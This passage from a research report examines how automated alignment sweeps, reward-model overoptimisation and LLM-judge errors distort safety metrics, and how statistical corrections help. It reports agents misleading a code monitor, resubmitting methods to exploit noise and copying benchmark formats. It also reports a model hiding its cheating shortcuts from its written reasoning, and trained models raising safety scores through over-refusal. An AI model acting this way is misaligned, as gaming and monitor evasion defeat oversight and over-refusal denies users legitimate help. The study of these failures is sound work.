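These types of error often occur together. A method might begin with small regressional errors and then push a model into a style of answer the judge has never seen, which adds an extremal error.

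### Experiments with reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a target changes as optimisation against its proxy strengthens. They worked with *reward models*, which learn from comparisons between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. Developers then train chat models to get high scores from these reward models.

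Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always favouring the answer with the higher gold score, so the labels contained no random errors. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. A trained proxy's mistakes about particular answers were systematic.

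They optimised against the proxies in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept, much as a sweep keeps the best of m interventions. In *reinforcement learning*, training repeatedly updates the language model to raise the proxy score. They measured the strength of optimisation with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of answers before and after optimisation. For best-of-n, it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

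As optimisation increased, the gold score first rose and then fell, although the proxy score went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold gain = d × (A − B × d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (A − B × ln d)

The constants A and B depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. The curve for best-of-n peaks at d = A/(2B) and returns to its starting level at d = A/B. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using results up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

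Larger proxies and more training comparisons produced higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies predicted the gold model's preferences hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Penalising KL divergence during reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the gold score at a given divergence.

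Gao and colleagues also prove that the gold score would always rise with the proxy score if the proxy's error were independent of the gold score and both were normally distributed. The observed fall in the gold score therefore needs another explanation. They expect that it is mostly extremal, meaning that the proxy fails on answers unlike those in its training data. Kwa and colleagues attribute the fall to dependence between error and quality, because the reward models they examined seemed to have light tails, but they leave open the possibility that the errors of OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails. The two explanations are compatible, since answers far from the training data could be worse and also be overrated more by the proxy.

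The experiment differs from an alignment sweep because best-of-n chooses among answers to one prompt, while a sweep chooses among training methods, whose errors may have a different distribution. The gold model is also only a substitute for human judgement, and Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports related patterns in other models, trained with methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. When GPT-4's preferences replaced the gold score, the curve for reinforcement learning again fitted the results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Long answers are a common way to exploit a preference score, but discouraging them did not prevent the decline.

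*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examined how much additional preference data helps. The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 candidate answers to each of 128 prompts. As the number of training comparisons increased from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score that selection could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. An ordinary logarithm fitted almost as well, but direct proportionality fitted badly.

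Their theory also implies that the amount of optimisation, measured by KL divergence, should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Optimising beyond that point risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes, while stopping earlier misses real improvement. More comparisons can reduce the proxy's systematic errors in this experiment because the proxy is trained on them, whereas running more test requests through a fixed judge does not reduce the judge's systematic errors.

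Aouad and colleagues also cite studies in which combining several reward models reduced overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues say in the title of one such study that these ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". If the reward models share many of their errors, Arbuzov's calculation for twelve judges may explain why some reward hacking remains.

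## What automated alignment sweeps have shown

The sweep at Anthropic that produced 1,601 methods is the fullest public record of automated safety research so far. Chen and colleagues, who published it in August 2026, scored the methods on public benchmarks and then checked some of them in other ways. The gains carried over to tests the agents had never seen when the metric combined several benchmarks, but most did not when the metric was a single benchmark.

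### How the study worked

Chen and colleagues chose ten *alignment failures*, unwanted behaviours that a deployed model could plausibly show, and ran a separate search for each. They aimed to improve small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. In each search, four AI agents first surveyed the research literature on the failure. Five others, running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours.

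Before training a model, an agent wrote a short paper describing its method, so that it could not invent the reasoning after seeing the result. An AI monitor read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or text from a stronger model. Training with an approved method took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the trained model, and the score went onto a leaderboard that the other agents could read before their next attempt.

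Each search optimised scores on three to five benchmarks. For jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals, the disguises were a string of adversarial text, a role-play persona and rewording. The agents knew the benchmark names and the model's starting scores but never saw the test items.

Chen and colleagues measure progress as *headroom closed*, the share of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score that a method covers:

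headroom closed = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline).

In the running example, a method that raises the refusal rate from 50 to 56 per cent closes 6 of the 50 remaining points, or 12 per cent of the headroom. A method that lowers the score has a negative value. The agents optimised the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which is the nth root of the product of n values. Closing 80 per cent of the headroom on one benchmark and 20 per cent on another therefore gives a mean of 40 per cent, and a single benchmark at or below its baseline makes the mean zero.

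Methods also had to pass a *capability gate*, a check that training had not damaged the model's general abilities. The gate used three standard tests: MMLU for knowledge, GSM8K for school mathematics and IFEval for following instructions. A method failed if, on any test, the trained model's 95 per cent confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's.

| Alignment failure | Unwanted behaviour | Methods proposed | Headroom closed by the best |
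|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | saying something under pressure that the model itself treats as false | 162 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | obeying instructions hidden in the data it processes | 149 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | complying with a disguised harmful request | 150 | 67% |
| Social bias | letting a person's demographic group shape the text | 169 | 60% |
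| Privacy violation | revealing or using personal information where it should not | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | taking covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 125 | 41% |
| Hallucination | making claims that the given source does not support | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | answering confidently without knowing | 177 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 216 | 26% |

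### Gains on several benchmarks carried over

The last column gives scores on the metric that the agents were optimising. For each failure, Chen and colleagues also held out a benchmark, which had to test the same kind of failure with new scenarios, another dataset or another format. In the held-out benchmark for prompt injection, for example, the model acts as an agent and receives the hidden instructions through its tools.

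For each of the ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. If the scored gains were unrelated to held-out performance and each comparison were a coin toss, this would happen about once in a thousand times. Selection cannot explain the result either, because nobody used the held-out scores to choose these ten methods. The test was easier for power seeking and privacy, where the held-out items came from another part of a benchmark that the agents had optimised for.

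For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose the method with the highest held-out score from among the leading methods and applied it to a model between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. The gain on the held-out benchmark persisted in every case.

The other check was an audit with Petri, a tool that uses one language model to try to provoke bad behaviour in another. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, invented a scenario, talked with the model being tested for one, three or five turns, and then rated the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every type of failure and at almost every conversation length.

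Nobody used this audit to select methods, and it has little in common with the benchmarks, so an error peculiar to one benchmark is unlikely to recur in it. Its results are therefore good evidence that much of the gain was real. However, the audit relied on a language model's judgement, as did some of the benchmarks, so the two could share some errors. Chen and colleagues describe all their evaluations as proxies for behaviour in deployment, and they did not test whether the gains last after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

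### Gains on one benchmark mostly did not

To find out whether the variety of benchmarks mattered, Chen and colleagues repeated the prompt-injection search with only one of them, Open Prompt Injection. They then scored the winner on the rest:

| Benchmark | Optimised? | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection | yes | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | no | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | no | 2.0% |
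| InjecAgent | no | 69.4% |

On the two Tensor Trust tests, whose attacks come from an online game, the method either did not help or made the model more vulnerable. Chen and colleagues conclude that the method had learned surface features of one benchmark. That seems too strong, since the gain carried over almost completely to InjecAgent, the agent test. A team that had seen only the 70.9 per cent could not have predicted whether the gain would carry over to a given test.

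In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, each of three teams of eight agents optimised one benchmark of harmful requests: HarmBench, JailbreakBench or StrongREJECT. Together, the teams proposed 1,188 methods and scored 453 of them. The median agent's best method closed 69.3 per cent of the headroom on HarmBench, 24.2 per cent on JailbreakBench and 79.2 per cent on StrongREJECT.

Each team's winner was then tested on three refusal benchmarks that it had not been optimised for. On average, all three winners scored within 0.03 of the untrained model, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores rose on one of these benchmarks and fell on the other two. The winners probably became better at refusing the kind of request in their own benchmark, but this is only a small part of what "resisting jailbreaks" means.

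The main jailbreak search is a useful comparison because it used the same material. Its agents had to improve on HarmBench and two JailbreakBench sets together, and their top method also improved on the held-out StrongREJECT benchmark. The search was scored by a geometric mean, which gives no credit to a trick that works on only one benchmark, so the agents had to find either a real improvement or an error shared by all the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues recommend optimising for as many benchmarks as possible because it is hard to predict how far gains on any one will generalise.

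### Would the gains survive a correction?

Chen and colleagues did not apply a multiple-comparison procedure to these results, but the benchmark sizes, about 200 test items on average, allow a rough calculation. The Bonferroni threshold for 453 tests at the 5 per cent level is a p-value of 0.00011, which requires a gain of about 3.7 standard errors.

How many standard errors a gain amounts to depends on the baseline, because closing 70 per cent of the headroom means a gain of 35 points from a baseline of 50 but only 17.5 from a baseline of 75. The table treats every item as pass or fail and the two models' scores as unrelated:

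| Single benchmark | Headroom closed | Baseline 25% | Baseline 50% | Baseline 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection | 70.9% | 12.6 | 8.2 | 5.0 |
| HarmBench | 69.3% | 12.2 | 8.0 | 4.8 |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% | 14.9 | 9.6 | 5.8 |

The last three columns give each gain in standard errors. Three of the four gains pass easily at any of these baselines, but the JailbreakBench gain passes only if the baseline was low.

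These figures are approximate because they leave out random variation between training runs and the agents' repeated use of the same items. However, the agents saw only total scores, which makes it hard to fit a method to particular items, and these omissions are unlikely to explain a gain of eight standard errors.

A Bonferroni correction would therefore have accepted the typical agent's best method on both HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and the method's effect on those metrics was real. The winning methods did at least as well on these two benchmarks, but their average gain elsewhere was close to zero.

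### Refusing more

A model that refuses every request scores well on a test made only of harmful requests. The jailbreak teams therefore worked under an *over-refusal gate*, which rejected a method if it made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

The rejected methods had much better safety scores than the accepted ones. On HarmBench, rejected methods closed 80.1 per cent of the headroom, compared with 28.6 per cent for accepted methods. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2 and 43.1 per cent. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6 per cent of harmless requests, while the gate required 58 per cent.

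Suppose again that the baseline was 50 per cent. A HarmBench method that closes 80.1 per cent of the headroom is then 9.7 standard errors above the baseline, and one that closes 28.6 per cent is 2.9 above. Without the gate, only the first method would have passed the Bonferroni threshold of 3.7.

The same thing happened on a larger scale when agents optimised models for the audit score itself. In two runs, each lasting a week, Chen and colleagues had twelve agents fine-tune GLM-4-32B and another twelve fine-tune Qwen2.5-72B. Each submission's score combined Petri ratings from 548 conversations across ten safety dimensions, such as self-harm, deception and harassment. Separate checks rejected models that produced incoherent text, showed signs of detecting the test, got significantly worse on any dimension or refused too often.

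On the smaller of the two models, the best submission that passed every gate closed 21.6 per cent of the headroom on the combined measure. The highest-scoring submission closed 48.0 per cent but failed the over-refusal gate. It beat the best passing submission on nine of the ten dimensions, often by a wide margin. On harassment, for example, it closed 88 per cent of the headroom, compared with 33 per cent. Of the 73 rejected submissions, 69 failed the over-refusal gate. On the 72-billion-parameter model, all 12 rejected submissions that outscored the winner also failed that gate.

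Both winners barely passed the over-refusal gate, as expected when a search can raise its score by refusing more until it reaches the limit. An auditing model rated over-refusal from 1 to 10, and a submission failed if the lower end of its confidence interval was above a fixed limit. For the smaller model, the limit and the lower end of the winner's interval were both 1.024. The other winner passed by 0.001.

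The smaller model's average rating rose only slightly, from 1.011 to 1.047. But the ratings came from the same adversarial conversations as the safety scores. Those conversations presumably contain few ordinary harmless requests, so people using the model might notice a larger change.

Trade-offs among the safety dimensions were much less of a problem. About a third of submissions on the smaller model and three fifths on the larger one improved all ten dimensions. The gate against a significant loss on any dimension rejected only two submissions across both runs.

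In a third experiment of this kind, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best solution closed 65 per cent of the gap on the audit, using about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8 closes 72 per cent. The comparison is biased towards the agent's solution, because the audit, which was an independent check in the main study, was the metric used to select that solution here.

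Cheating that a model doesn't mention is harder to look for than over-refusal. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. Terms associated with cheating shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of such shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them grew from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent, so anyone who measured cheating by reading the reasoning would have recorded an improvement.

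### Audits down the leaderboard

Most of the audits in the main study covered only the selected winners. For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from lower on the leaderboard, with 100 three-turn conversations for each. They ranked only methods that had passed the capability gate and had improved on every scored benchmark. Lower ratings are safer:

| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
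|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard (1st percentile) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods with higher scores were generally safer on the audit, which is some evidence against dismissing benchmarks altogether. On prompt injection, for example, the rating fell from 8.7 to 2.5 by the middle of the ranking.

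The lowest-ranked deception method is the exception. It raised the score on every deception benchmark but made the model significantly worse on the audit (8.1 against 7.5). A team that kept every method with a positive score would have kept this one. But its gain on the metric was barely above zero, so a multiple-comparison procedure would probably have rejected it, which makes this case a stronger argument for requiring statistical evidence than for distrusting such evidence.

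Higher scores brought little further improvement above the median. The top-scoring method on deception was not measurably safer than the median method (5.65 against 5.42, each with a margin of about 0.6). On prompt injection, methods up to the median accounted for 6.2 of the 6.6 points of improvement.

Chen and colleagues offer three possible explanations and leave the question open. Once a method does well enough on the benchmarks, higher scores may carry no further information about safety. Models this small, trained for half an hour, may be unable to get much safer. Or safety may still be improving with the score, but too slowly for this experiment to detect. Selection could also produce the same effect by concentrating error in the highest scores. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

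Another pair of runs compares winners directly. Chen and colleagues repeated the searches on sycophancy and power seeking with one extra rule, that a judge had to find each proposal sufficiently novel before the agents could train it:

| Failure | Headroom closed, ordinary search | Headroom closed, novel methods only | Audit of the novel winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 23% | 34% | worse than the ordinary winner |
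| Power seeking | 41% | 41% | far safer than the ordinary winner |

On sycophancy, the higher-scoring winner was less safe, and barely better than the untrained model. On power seeking, two methods with the same score differed greatly on the audit. These results are only suggestive because there was one run of each kind, but neither is what one would expect if the score reliably ranked the best methods.

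### Luck in the scores

Sampling noise also affected the study. Chen and colleagues point out that each winning score is the best of roughly 150 and therefore too high on average. With 200 items and a score near 50 per cent, the standard error of one benchmark score is about 3.5 points, or 7 per cent of the headroom, and averaging four benchmarks halves that. If all 150 methods were equally good, the luckiest would appear to close about 9 per cent more of the headroom than it really did.

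The real bias is probably smaller, because the methods differ in quality and all face the same test items. It could still be a noticeable part of the 26 per cent figure for sycophancy, but it hardly matters for the 82 per cent figure for deception. The bias doesn't affect the ten held-out successes, because each winner's held-out score was a new measurement.

The bias does affect a comparison with human researchers. Chen and colleagues asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for training methods and received 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. But no failure had more than seven human ideas, while the agents produced about 150 for most failures, and the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

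Whole searches also vary by chance. Chen and colleagues removed parts of the agents' set-up on the sycophancy task, where the best result after 150 methods had been 23.3 per cent of the headroom with the full set-up. It fell to 17.1 per cent without the shared leaderboard, and rose to 29.4 per cent when the agents lost internet access but kept a survey of the literature. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than these gaps, so the gaps don't show that either change had an effect.

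Other AI models read the records of all 1,601 attempts by the agents and found cheating in 39, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, the agent tried to exploit noise by submitting the same method again in the hope of a better score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases the agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its code. Some attempts fell into more than one group.

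Only one of the 39 attempts, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none won. Statistics can account for reruns if the software counts every submission as a further test. But copying a benchmark's format, if it works, raises the metric effect itself, which counting tests cannot correct. Here the safeguard was the monitor, and the attempts were fairly easy to catch, since Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

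The capability gate also missed real losses because of noise. It misses any drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points, because each test has only 200 or 300 questions. All ten winners scored lower than their original models on IFEval, the instruction-following test, and five of them lost between 9.5 and 12 points. Each of these drops is within the margin of error, but a drop in all ten is hard to attribute to chance. The comparisons are not independent, however, because the ten winners come from only five original models and all answered the same 200 prompts. Chen and colleagues say the gate "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged".

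## Estimating the metric's error with human labels and known-null interventions

Held-out benchmarks and audits can show that a gain failed to carry over to another test, but a hypothesis test about θ requires an estimate of b or a limit on its size. Researchers can estimate b with human labels or with interventions known to have no effect on safety. If they can only put an upper limit on b, they can test against that limit.

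### Prediction-powered inference

Human labels cost too much to collect for every answer, while an LLM judge is cheap but makes systematic errors. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a small number of labels to correct a large number of judge scores. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it for scientists who have many machine predictions and few real measurements. To apply it to one method in a sweep, researchers would:

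1. Have the baseline and the trained model answer the same requests.
2. Have the judge mark every answer. For each request, let J be 1 if the judge marks only the trained model's answer as a refusal, −1 if it marks only the baseline's, and 0 if it marks both alike.
3. Choose n of the requests at random and have people label both answers without knowing which model wrote them. Let H be the same difference according to the human labels.
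4. Average J over the N requests without human labels, which gives the judge's estimate of the gain.
5. Average J − H over the n labelled requests. This is the judge's average error on the gain, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the *rectifier*.
6. Subtract the rectifier from the judge's estimate.

In symbols,

corrected gain = mean(J) − mean(J − H)

standard error = √(Var(J)/N + Var(J − H)/n).

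The corrected gain is right on average however poor the judge is, because any average error in the first term also appears in the second. A poor judge only makes J − H more variable, which widens the confidence interval.

Take the apologetic method, whose openings lead the judge to count a refusal on an extra 6 per cent of requests. Suppose that the judge makes no other mistakes, and that the two models' answers differ by chance on a quarter of the requests, equally often in each direction. With 4,000 judged requests and another 400 that people have labelled as well, typical results in percentage points would be:

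| Data | Estimated gain | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 6.0 | 0.8 | 4.4 to 7.6 |
| Human labels alone | 0 | 2.5 | −4.9 to 4.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0 | 1.4 | −2.8 to 2.8 |

The judge's scores are badly misleading on their own, but with the correction they make the interval about 40% narrower than it would be with the human labels alone.

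*PPI++* (2023) refines the method by giving the judge's scores a weight that depends on how informative they are. A useless judge gets a weight near zero, so the result is essentially never worse than using the human labels alone. Arawjo gives a formula for the *effective sample size*, the number of human labels that would be as informative as the combination:

N_eff = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N_total)).

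Here N_total is the total number of requests, labelled and unlabelled, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores. In the example ρ² is about 0.8, so 400 labelled requests are worth about 1,460. Even unlimited judge scores can multiply the value of the labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), which is 5 here and 1.7 when ρ² is 0.4. In simulations, Arawjo found no dependable benefit when ρ² was 0.2, and advises against using a judge with a lower ρ².

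The correction can also reveal an improvement that the judge has hidden. In Arawjo's writing-style demonstration on synthetic data, the judge's bias toward longer texts made a true gain of 1.5 points look like a loss of 0.08 (interval −1.15 to 0.98). With human labels for 15 outputs per version, the corrected estimate was +1.43 points (interval 0.53 to 2.32). Across 60 random versions of the data, the uncorrected estimate averaged +0.24 and the corrected one +1.46, and the correction reversed the verdict in about 63 per cent of them.

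Arawjo tested the correction with real judges by repeating the essay analysis with 300 random choices of which essays to label. The corrected test found a spurious difference between topics in 5.0 per cent of the repetitions, while the uncorrected test found one in all of them.

### Conditions on the labels

The labelled requests must be a random sample of the requests in the test. People who label only the answers that look suspicious will measure the judge's error on those answers, which may be very different from its average error.

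*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the judge must also be independent of the labelled data. Arawjo compares even informal adjustments, such as reading the disagreements and rewording the judge's instructions, to p-hacking, because the judge then fits the labelled answers better than the rest and the rectifier comes out too small. A sweep can also break this independence, because later methods may fit the labelled requests if the agents can learn how their earlier methods scored on them.

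Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per condition, and the accompanying software does not report a result with fewer than 15. Perfect agreement on a small sample is especially misleading, because the calculation then assumes that the judge is flawless. Arawjo suggests adding two artificial disagreements per condition, one in each direction, which leaves the estimated error at zero but keeps its uncertainty above zero.

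Because b differs between interventions, labels on one model's answers do not correct another model's score. Labelling 400 answers from each of 1,000 methods would take 400,000 labels. A team could instead screen the methods with the judge and label only the best 20, which would take about 8,400 labels, including 400 for the baseline. The labelled answers should come from new requests, because the finalists were selected partly for chance high scores on the original ones. Applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the 20 corrected p-values would then control the false discovery rate for effects measured by human labels rather than by the judge.

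### Correcting for the judge's error rates

For pass-or-fail scores, Lee and colleagues recommend an older correction that uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity:

true rate = (judged rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, a judged refusal rate of 60.25 per cent is corrected to (0.6025 − 0.05)/0.85, or 65 per cent. Researchers estimate sensitivity and specificity from a *calibration set* of answers with human labels, and the confidence interval has to allow for the uncertainty in both estimates. In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labelled ones, Lee and colleagues found that their interval contained the true rate about 95 per cent of the time. The interval from the raw scores almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled.

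This correction still works when the calibration set and the test set contain different shares of refusals, which matters to a team that wants to reuse an old set of labelled answers. Prediction-powered inference does not work in that case, because the judge's average error depends on the share of each kind of answer.

Reusing the judge's measured sensitivity and specificity across a sweep is risky, however. The correction assumes that both rates are the same on the labeled answers and the new ones, but an intervention that changes a model's style can change them. Suppose a team measures the rates on the baseline's answers and applies them to the apologetic method. The correction then makes the error worse by raising the spurious gain from 6 points to 6/0.85, or 7.1 points. The team needs labels on the new model's answers to notice that the specificity has fallen.

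Combining human labels with a judge in this way does not always improve on using the labels alone. Lee and colleagues examined seven judges on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. They found that none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat the same number of human labels used directly, though one judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

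### Errors that the labels miss

Let θ_H be the effect that the human labels would show with unlimited requests of the kind in the test. The systematic error then splits into two parts:

b = (μ − θ_H) + (θ_H − θ).

The first part is the judge's error, which the labels can estimate. The second is every other difference between the test and the safety property, and the labels contain no information about it. For the method that learned to refuse role-play requests, every answer had the correct label, but μ was 7.6 points and θ was −0.8. The rectifier would be zero, so all 8.4 points of error would remain. The rectifier would also fail to correct the metric for a model that refuses harmful requests only when it recognises a test.

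Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to certain differences between the labelled data and the population of interest. This might help if researchers know how the mix of requests differs in deployment, but not if the model behaves differently there.

Human labelers' mistakes also end up in θ_H − θ. If the labelers too mistake an apology for a refusal, they will confirm the judge's error. Arawjo points out that the correction cannot create agreement where human raters disagree, and that the quality of each label matters more when there are few labels.

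### The empirical null

The spread of scores in a large sweep also provides some evidence about the sweep's errors. *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (Efron, 2008) showed how to use such evidence in studies that compare thousands of genes between two groups of patients. Each gene has a *z-value*, roughly its estimated effect divided by the standard error. In theory, the z-values of genes with no effect follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

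Efron checks this theory against the data. If at least 90 per cent of the genes have no effect, most of the z-values near zero should come from them. A normal curve fitted to this central peak therefore estimates the actual distribution of z-values for genes with no effect. Efron calls this curve the *empirical null* and uses it in place of the theoretical distribution.

The choice between the theoretical and the empirical null can decide the outcome of a study. One dataset covered 3,226 genes in 15 breast cancer patients with two different mutations. At a false discovery rate of 10 per cent, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure found 107 genes with the theoretical null and none with the empirical null, because the central peak was much wider than the theoretical null predicts. In an HIV dataset the peak was narrower than predicted, and switching to the empirical null raised the number of discoveries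 from 22 to 180. Efron suggests several explanations for a wide peak, including unmeasured differences between the patients, such as age, and correlations between measurements that should be independent.

In a sweep, the empirical null would account for small errors that affect most interventions. If b has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error is 0.7 points, and most interventions have no effect on safety, the z-values will have a standard deviation of about 2.4 instead of 1.

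The empirical null would miss large errors that affect only a minority of methods. In the earlier sweep of 1,000 methods, the 750 inert ones would form the central peak, while the 150 metric-only methods and the 100 safer ones would both appear at around 6 points. The empirical null would then match the theoretical one and leave the safety false discovery rate at 62 per cent. If most methods improved safety slightly, the empirical null would treat their real effects as error. The way agents choose candidates may also distort the peak. *Rejoinder* (2008), Efron's reply to comments on the paper, gives preselection of cases as a further reason to distrust the theoretical null.

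### Negative controls in drug safety

Drug-safety researchers study medical records to see whether patients who take a drug are more likely to have a particular illness, but those patients may differ from others in ways that the records don't show. A *negative control* is a drug that nobody believes causes the illness, so researchers don't have to guess that its effect is zero. Any effect that a study finds for it must come from chance or systematic error.

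Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014), in *Interpreting observational studies*, repeated three published analyses with similar data, then ran each analysis again on a set of negative controls. To qualify, a drug had to have no mention of the illness on its label, no entry as a cause in a standard reference book and no published study that blamed it. The data were sufficient for 34 control drugs for acute liver injury and 46 for bleeding in the upper digestive tract. About 5 per cent should have been significant by chance:

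| Study design | Illness | Significant controls | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort (takers of the drug against similar patients) | liver injury | 17 of 34 | 2 of 34 |
| Case–control (patients with bleeding against those without) | bleeding | 33 of 46 | 5 of 46 |
| Self-controlled (the same patients on and off the drug) | bleeding | 33 of 46 | 3 of 46 |

The calibration in the last column treats the systematic error of a new drug as a draw from the same distribution as the errors of the controls. Schuemie and colleagues fit a normal distribution to the controls' effects, after allowing for the sampling noise in each. If that distribution has mean b̄ and standard deviation β, the calibrated one-sided p-value for an observed effect X is

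p = 1 − Φ((X − b̄) / √(β² + SE²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. More data shrink SE but leave β unchanged. Schuemie and colleagues work with effects instead of Efron's z-values for this reason. A z-value grows with the sample even if the effect is pure bias, and they found that z-value methods accepted tiny effects of widely used drugs from an analysis that was plainly biased.

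In the case–control analysis, a typical control drug appeared to multiply the odds of bleeding by about 2.5. Sertraline, the antidepressant under study, had an odds ratio of 2.2, with an ordinary p-value below 0.001 and a calibrated p-value of 0.71. The tuberculosis drug isoniazid had an odds ratio of 4.0 for liver injury, and this association remained significant after calibration (p = 0.01).

A later study compared this calibration directly with a correction for multiple tests. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, looked for side effects of the 2009 swine flu vaccine, with a new test each month for nine months. Their negative controls were 93 outcomes that the vaccine should not cause, such as a bruised toe. With a target of 5 per cent, these shares of the usable controls raised a false alarm:

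| Correction | Comparison with an earlier year | Self-controlled design |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| Repeated testing only | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Systematic error only | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

In the first design, correcting for repeated tests still left more than three times the intended number of false alarms. The self-controlled design had little systematic error, but the researchers could not have known this without the controls.

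### Known-null interventions in a sweep

A *known-null intervention* would serve the same purpose in a safety sweep. It is a change that researchers know does not affect the safety property, and they train and score it exactly like the candidates.

Suppose a method gains 2 points with a standard error of 0.7, so its ordinary one-sided p-value is about 0.002. The team also runs 50 known-null interventions, whose gains average zero with a standard deviation of 1.66 points. Sampling noise alone would give a standard deviation of 0.7, and since variances add, the extra spread is √(1.66² − 0.7²), or 1.5 points. Dividing the method's gain by 1.66 instead of 0.7 gives a calibrated z-value of 1.2 and raises the p-value to about 0.11.

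Testing the method on more requests would hardly help. Even with unlimited data, the p-value would still be 0.09. A gain would have to be at least about 2.5 points to reach a p-value of 0.05, and more than 5.8 points to pass a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 methods.

Good controls are hard to design. Retraining the baseline with another random seed certainly doesn't harm the comparison, but it reveals only noise. Schuemie and colleagues similarly warn that in a study of diet, the last digit of someone's postcode would be a useless control because it has no bias, while other foods would probably be good controls. Controls for a refusal benchmark should therefore change what might confuse the judge, such as length, tone and layout, without changing the model's willingness to help. Training can have side effects, so the team would need human labels to confirm that this willingness hadn't changed.

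Rewriting the baseline's answers avoids this doubt because the model itself does not change. Eiras and colleagues in effect ran a known-null intervention when they turned answers into stories with the same content, and the share of answers that one judge rated safe rose by 16 points. This kind of control can reveal errors in the judge, but not errors in the choice of requests or changes in how a model behaves under test.

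Negative controls are also of little use for detecting errors that shrink real effects. If a judge records only 85 per cent of every true gain, it still records zero for an intervention that does nothing. In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) suggest using positive controls, which are cases with a known effect, for such errors. They also warn that calibration makes researchers miss more real effects.

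The main assumption is that the controls' errors resemble those of the interventions under study. Nobody can test this directly, and Schuemie and colleagues call it a "leap of faith" in the vaccine study, though a smaller one than assuming no error at all. Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego simulated data with several kinds of bias in *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* (2022). In most cases, calibrated confidence intervals contained the true effect more often than uncalibrated ones, but the improvement was small when the controls did not share the bias of the effect under study. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, of which only 4.3 per cent explained why the controls should share the bias.

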